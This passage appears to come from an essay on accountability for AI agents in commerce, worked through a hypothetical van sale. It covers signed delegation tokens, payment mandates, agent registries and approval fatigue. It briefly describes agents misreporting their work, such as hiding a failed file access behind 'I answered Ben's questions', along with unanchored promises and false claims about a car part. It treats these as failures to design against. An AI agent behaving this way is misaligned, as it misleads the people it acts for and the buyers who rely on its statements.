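*Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) argues that a merchant who receives an order from an agent needs to know which agent sent it, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to buy. Banks have the same problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that some have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that banks have no agreed way to check what a customer authorised. EU law already requires, in most cases, a notice that Ben is talking to an AI, but he wouldn't learn any of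 this from it.

The simplest tool is an agent identifier, a unique code for one agent, much like a car's number plate. It helps Ben only if someone has linked it to a person. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose making the link with the same technology that lets a calendar app read a traveller's flight bookings. In Ana's case it would work like this:

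1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token, a small digital document, about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which contains its identifier and perhaps a description of what it can and can't do.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both her token and the agent's. It sets out what the agent may do for her, when the permission expires, and how to check whether she has withdrawn it.
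4. The agent presents these tokens to the marketplace, which checks them before letting it deal with buyers.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the document. Ana would therefore find it hard to deny delegating the sale, and the agent couldn't widen its own permission. The marketplace could check the signature for Ben and show him a line such as "AI agent for Ana, verified seller".

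The tokens are only as reliable as the identity check at the start. Birch warns that if the chain of authority begins with a shell company, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". South and colleagues would allow a link to an ordinary email account, but the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun could easily have opened one. An agent that sells vans should be traceable to someone whose documents or bank account the provider has checked.

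### Limits that other people can check

Ana also has to say what the agent may do, but South and colleagues think plain language alone is too ambiguous to enforce. They suggest that a person describe the limits in her own words, have a language model turn them into exact rules, and then check the rules. If Ana writes "use my van invoices but stay out of my other email", the rules might let the agent open one folder and nothing else. Ordinary software can enforce these rules even if someone tricks the agent. Ana may still miss a mistake in the translation, as South and colleagues admit, and a long list of rules makes that more likely.

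The credential can also list what an agent is unable to do. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor uses an agent that reads only text, but a medical portal treats it as able to use everything in a patient's file. The agent ignores a specialist's video and adds a standard note that it hasn't used all the available information. The doctor overlooks the note and may choose the wrong treatment. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video. If a credential had shown that Ana's agent had no repair records, Ben would have known not to rely on it about the belt.

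Delegation can continue down a chain. If Ana's agent asks a second agent to negotiate, the second should not gain powers the first never had. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from 2026, describes credentials that enforce this mathematically, so that each delegation can keep or narrow the permissions but never widen them. It also describes a way to cancel one link in the chain without stopping a shared agent from working for other people.

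With a checked statement of the agent's authority, Ben would rely less on the legal rules about apparent authority, because he could see what Ana had allowed. But the statement might overstate that authority, and Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential that does so would bind the principal. I think it should if the principal signed it, because she, unlike the listener, had a chance to correct it.

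### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies have developed signed delegation furthest, mainly to protect shops and banks from disputed purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can prove that a customer authorised it to buy something. Suppose Ben buys a different van and sends his own agent to find a timing belt kit for no more than $150.

1. The agent drafts Ben's limits as two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Ben reads and signs them on a trusted screen, which a language model must not control. Otherwise the agent could show him one thing and have him sign another.
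2. The mandates name the agent's own key, so that no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as is practical.
3. The agent finds a kit for $140, and the shop signs the exact contents of the basket.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket. A hash, a short code calculated from the basket's contents, ties the mandates to it.
5. The shop checks that the basket fits Ben's limits, and the companies handling the payment check the payment.
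6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If Ben is present when the agent finds the kit, he can approve the final basket himself instead. In either case, the mandates and receipts show what he authorised and what the shop agreed to sell. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) adds that the buyer's side signs a document that already includes the shop's signature, so neither side can change the terms afterwards without being detected.

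These documents would make it hard for Ben to claim that he never authorised the purchase, but they wouldn't show that the kit fits his van. If the shop included "fits 2015 models" in the signed basket, Ben could prove that the shop had made that claim, but he would still need to find out whether it was true. The specification leaves it to others to decide how to handle disputes and how one shopping agent might pass a mandate to another.

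A marketplace could adapt the same method for sellers. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits if they specify how to check them. Ana might then sign a mandate that lets her agent hold the van for up to seven days, though AP2 does not yet include such a mandate.

### A public register of agents

Blycha and colleagues propose a scheme closer to a register of companies, which they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. They argue that current technical standards can show what an agent has permission to do on a computer, but not who is legally responsible for it. In their example, a bank's payment agent deals with a customer's treasury agent. Contracts and company policies limit what each agent may agree to, but neither agent can read these documents during the transaction.

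Under this scheme, each company would register its agent with an independent registry, which links the agent to an identified legal person. A written mandate sets the agent's powers, both in ordinary legal language and in clauses that a computer can apply. Before each act that the mandate covers, separate software checks the act against these clauses and allows it, blocks it, or refers it to a person or another system. When two companies' agents deal with each other, the software on each side signs a record of the rules it applied and its decision. Other software compares these records and notes any mismatch, though usually only after the act has gone through. A company can also revoke its agent's authority, which ends the authority of any agents that received theirs from that agent.

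Someone can avoid the scheme by copying a freely available model and running it unregistered on private hardware, so registered parties would have to refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues were still running simulations in November 2026 to see whether the scheme reduces harm. It would also be a lot of work for someone selling one van. It makes more sense for banks, or for a marketplace that could register one sales agent on behalf of thousands of sellers and keep its own list of who they are.

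### What people already use

Agents have begun to buy real goods under some of these arrangements. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had bought from independent European merchants, including lastminute.com, and said it was working with more than 30 card issuers. Merchants could recognise the agents through Visa's directory, and cardholders authorised the payments with passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key. Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce* reports that all its European issuers can take part in its Agent Pay programme, though the banks' completed transactions were controlled ones on Mastercard's platform.

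Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent with Google to record what a customer asked an agent to do. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* quotes the company's chief digital officer, who said that if something goes wrong, "everyone needs facts, not guesswork". According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, Mastercard published the specification first and planned to build it into Agent Pay later.

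| Means | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Card networks' lists of known agents | In use for some real purchases |
| Signed AP2 mandates | Published specification |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is built to fit | In use, but only 26 sites had adopted it by September 2026 |
| Verifiable Intent | Published specification |
| South and colleagues' delegation tokens | Proposal based on widely used login standards |
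| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Proposal, with simulations under way |

The figure for the commerce protocol comes from *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026). Birch points out that registration with a card network doesn't give anyone portable, legally recognised proof of whom an agent represents and what that person has authorised. In October, Meta, the software company Sierra and several partners announced a newer standard, the Personal Agent Protocol. It lets customers choose whether their agents can only read their accounts or also change them. But Neely (2026) notes in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that the standard doesn't by itself determine who answers when an agent makes a mistake.

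### Reports, opinions and promises

All these schemes are better at controlling what an agent does than what it tells people. A rule can stop Ana's agent from opening her email, but it can't easily stop the agent from writing that the belt is new. To prevent such a claim, the agent has to treat different kinds of sentences differently.

A report about the van should come with a source. If the agent has an invoice, it can write, "A garage invoice from March lists a new timing belt", and attach a copy that shows the van's registration number. Ben can then check that the agent read the invoice correctly and that the invoice is for the right van.

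This sentence commits Ana to less than "the van has a new belt" does, because it would still be true if the garage had charged for a belt it never fitted. An agent that always reports documents like this gives Ben better evidence but less of Ana's word, and on the assurance view he may have lost something. The marketplace could therefore let him ask Ana to confirm that the van has a new belt. If she remembers the repair and presses "confirm", she does what Sparrow and Flenady call vouching, and Ben has her word as well as the invoice.

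The agent should label any opinion or general remark. "Belts like this often last ten years" might be useful, but Ben should know that this is general information from the model and not something Ana has said about her van.

The agent should be able to make a promise only by taking the action needed to keep it. To promise to hold the van, for example, it should have to use a marketplace function that blocks other sales through the site. This would prevent most of the unanchored promises that Tang and colleagues found, in which models promised things and never took the necessary step.

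Another program could check each message before it goes out and stop any report without a source or promise without a matching hold. It would miss some, especially if it was also a language model, so Ben's screen should list every hold in force. He could then see when a friendly sentence about Friday has no matching hold.

### Selling the van again

Suppose the marketplace asks Ana to fill in a short form instead of typing "sell the van, be helpful". The form takes a few minutes and avoids the kind of vague instruction that made cheating easier in experiments by Köbis and colleagues. She signs it, and it lasts 30 days unless she withdraws it.

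| Subject | What Ana signs | What Ben sees |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | "Report what my invoices show, and attach them. If there is no invoice, say so and ask me." | All of it |
| Price | "Accept $5,700 or more." | Only that an agreed price is valid |
| Holds | "Hold the van for one buyer at a time, for up to seven days. I will honour the hold." | All of it |
| Anything else about the sale | "Ask me first." | All of it |

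Ben can't see the lowest price the agent may accept, because he would offer exactly that. The marketplace can check an offer against that price and tell him only whether the agent had authority to accept.

"I will honour the hold" is Ana's own promise about her own behaviour, and the agent only adds Ben's name and a date. This answers an objection that Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would raise, that the agent still can't promise anything for Ana. He relies on Promise Theory, an account of how independent agents cooperate, on which each can promise only its own behaviour because it controls nothing else. Ana's agent doesn't control her keys. The wording of Ana's promise also satisfies Owens, who thinks that a promisor must communicate an intention to bind herself, which Ana's original instruction didn't clearly do.

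When Ben asks about the belt, the agent finds no invoice and writes, "I have no record of a new timing belt. I've asked Ana, and I suggest you have a mechanic look at it before you buy." It doesn't add that Ana has probably taken good care of the van. If she replies that she has never changed the belt, the agent passes this on as her statement. If she doesn't reply, Ben at least knows he has to find out for himself.

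Ben still likes the van and asks for time to arrange the money. He pays $20, which will come off the price if he buys. In England, this payment should also make the hold a contract that a court would enforce. Ana puts down $200, and the agent writes: "Ana will keep the van for you at $6,000 until 6 p.m. on Friday. Only you can end this hold early. If she sells the van to anyone else before then, she breaks this promise and owes you at least $200."

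The wording matters because, as Owens argues, a person who may pay instead of performing hasn't given the other person control. If the message had read "Ana will hold the van or pay you $200", she could have sold it on Thursday for $6,400 and paid Ben without breaking a promise. The $200 is also only a minimum, since a similar van might cost Ben another $1,000.

On Thursday a man comes to Ana's house and offers her $6,400 in cash. In the original story, she didn't know about the promise, but now her listing shows that Ben has a hold until Friday. She can refuse the man or ask Ben to release her, perhaps for $100. If he agrees, the record shows that he released her, and if he refuses, she has to wait.

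The software can't stop Ana from handing over the keys anyway. If she does, and marks the van as sold, the agent immediately writes to tell Ben that she has broken the hold, so that he doesn't make a wasted trip. The marketplace sends him the $200 and returns his $20. The agent shouldn't apologise in Ana's name, because she may not be sorry. It gives Ben a way to write to her directly, and if she ignores him for three days, a named employee of the marketplace takes over. That employee can correct the listing and pay small claims, such as Ben's $80 train fare, without asking anyone.

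Both Ana and Ben can see the whole record, and neither can edit it. If Ana says nothing about the sale, Ben may still turn up on Friday to find an empty driveway, but he can prove what she promised him.

### When approval becomes a formality

Ana's form sends her everything unusual for approval. If forty buyers each asked five questions and she had to approve every answer, she would get 200 requests, and by the second evening she would probably be pressing "yes" without reading. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue.

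This creates a danger that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). When an automated system fails, the person supervising it may take the blame although she had little control over what happened, much as part of a car crumples to absorb a crash. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the control room operators. A light on their panel had gone out when the system told a valve to close, so they thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open.

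Ana would be in a similar position if the agent misread an invoice and showed her only the sentence "new timing belt in March", with a button to approve it. Ben would have a person to blame, but blaming her would be unfair. Hohenstein and Jung found that people can also blame an AI for something they would otherwise blame on a person, so if the approval step is badly designed, Ben might also excuse Ana when she was careless.

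Approval means more when the agent asks for it rarely. Blycha and colleagues mention a tiger-shaped bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half with the ruler's half before he mobilised fifty or more armoured soldiers, unless beacon fires signalled an emergency. The ruler didn't have to approve every patrol. Similarly, the agent might need Ana's approval only for prices below $5,700, holds longer than a week, and claims about parts that could wreck the engine.

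Some models already try to judge when to ask. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model fills in routine gaps itself but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. This helps, but the model decides what counts as consequential, and it may miss that a sentence about a belt could lead to a ruined engine. Fixed limits are cruder but easier to check.

When a request reaches Ana, it should show her the invoice beside the sentence and let her answer "I don't know" as easily as "yes". If she doesn't know, the agent would tell Ben so. If she approves a claim after seeing only the agent's mistaken summary, the company that designed the screen should bear most of the loss, because it gave her no real chance to catch the mistake.

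### What the agent tells Ana

Ana can correct mistakes only if she hears about them, so the agent has to be as honest with her as with Ben. It could mislead her just by leaving out something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

An omission of this kind could easily lead to the false statement about the belt. Suppose the invoice folder won't open, so the agent guesses at the answers to Ben's questions and then tells Ana, "I answered Ben's questions about repairs." That is true, but Ana will assume the agent used her invoices, and she has no reason to check.

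The marketplace should instruct its agents to report such obstacles, but it needn't rely on them. The software that manages the folder detects the agent's failed attempt to open it, so it can add "invoice folder unavailable" to Ana's summary whatever the agent writes. It should put the notice next to the answer about the belt, because she might overlook a general warning at the bottom, as the doctor overlooked the note about the patient's file.

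The software can detect when a file is missing but not when the agent has misunderstood one, and Pan and colleagues found that agents sometimes misled their own users about offers. Ana's summary should therefore link to the original messages. She probably won't read them all, but she can check the few that concern money, repairs or promises.

### Identification and privacy

Identification protects Ben but can reduce Ana's privacy. If she logs in through one identity provider, that company may be able to follow her agents across many services. South and colleagues warn that it could become a single point of surveillance. Buyers might also learn too much about her. For example, a woman who has left a violent partner may want to sell a van without giving every stranger her name and address.

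Technical methods can reduce the loss of privacy. A person can use a different pseudonym with each service, which makes her activities harder to connect. She can also use credentials that reveal only selected facts, for example that she is an adult and has a verified bank account. Verifiable Intent uses selective disclosure to give each party only the information it needs. In Blycha and colleagues' scheme, the public record shows that an identified person is responsible for an agent without naming them. The registrar holds the name, and the other party to a deal learns it from what the agent presents.

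Ben can ask about a belt without having Ana's address, as long as he knows that someone has it and will pass on his complaint. If he has a serious legal claim, the marketplace should have to either release her name or, if it has a good reason to keep the name secret, such as a risk of violence, pay the claim itself and recover the money from her. Otherwise privacy would protect dishonest sellers as well as those in danger.

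### Can Ana disclaim everything?

Once agents can bind their principals, sellers will have a reason to add a notice such as "My assistant makes mistakes, and nothing it says commits me." If every seller used it, Ben would again have no one to hold to the agent's words, though he would have been warned.

Burgess realistically describes how such notices work in software. Users have accepted terms that make them responsible for using a tool safely, but they often did so long ago and "with only half a thought". He thinks this moves responsibility to them unless the tool has serious bugs, although an agent's owner keeps ultimate responsibility for it. That may be reasonable for Ana, who chose to use the agent, but it is much less so for Ben, who only answered an advertisement.

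A complete ban on disclaimers would go too far, because Ana may know nothing about the engine. The marketplace could instead make her disclaim subjects in advance, and then stop the agent from discussing them. If she won't stand behind anything said about repairs, the agent would have to tell Ben that it can't answer questions about them. Owens noted that it is odd to make a statement and add "don't take my word for it", and this rule would prevent agents from doing so hundreds of times a day.

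Ana could still disclaim every subject, but then her agent could do little more than repeat the advertisement, and buyers would probably prefer a seller whose agent could answer their questions. The rule would work less well where buyers had no alternative, such as when the only airline on a route refused to be bound by anything its chatbot said about refunds. In those cases, the law may have to decide which commitments a business can't disclaim.

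### Does a deposit give Ben an assurance?

The $500 deposit considered earlier would compensate Ben if the claim about the belt proved false, even if Ana refused to talk to him. If the money is hers, the deposit also seems to give him evidence that the claim is true, since a seller who risks $500 presumably has good reason to believe it.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose that buyers will pay $300 more for a van with a new belt, and let *p* be the chance that Ana loses the deposit. If she cares only about money, the claim is worth making whenever

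*p* × $500 < $300

and so whenever *p* is below 60%. She could think that the claim was more likely false than true and still come out ahead on average. The chance of losing the deposit is also smaller than the chance that the claim is false, because some buyers never find out. To deter sellers with more than a 5% chance of losing it, the deposit would have to be $300 ÷ 0.05 = $6,000, the whole price of the van. Few private sellers could spare that much, including honest ones.

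Insurance would avoid the need for cash. Blycha and colleagues suggest that insurers could use the record of an agent's acts to set their prices. An insurer might well charge more for a model that often guesses, which would give Ana a reason to choose one that guesses less. But if the insurer paid for every false statement her agent made, she would have less reason to check what it said, so she should have to pay the first $100 or so herself.

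Neither a deposit nor an insurance policy is an assurance in Moran's sense. If a marketplace took $500 from every seller automatically, the money would protect Ben even though Ana had not freely taken responsibility for anything. If she chooses to put down $500, her choice is some evidence of her confidence, but it gives Ben's sister as much reason as Ben to believe that the belt is new, although only Ben can collect the money. The deposit also doesn't oblige Ana to explain how she knows.

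Ana can confirm the claim to Ben, agree to answer his questions about it, and also deposit $500 in case she is wrong. Moran would say that her confirmation gives Ben an assurance, even without the money. A reductionist would say that Ben just has several pieces of evidence. They could still agree on how to design the marketplace, because the confirmation, the invoice and the deposit are each useful to Ben whichever view is right.
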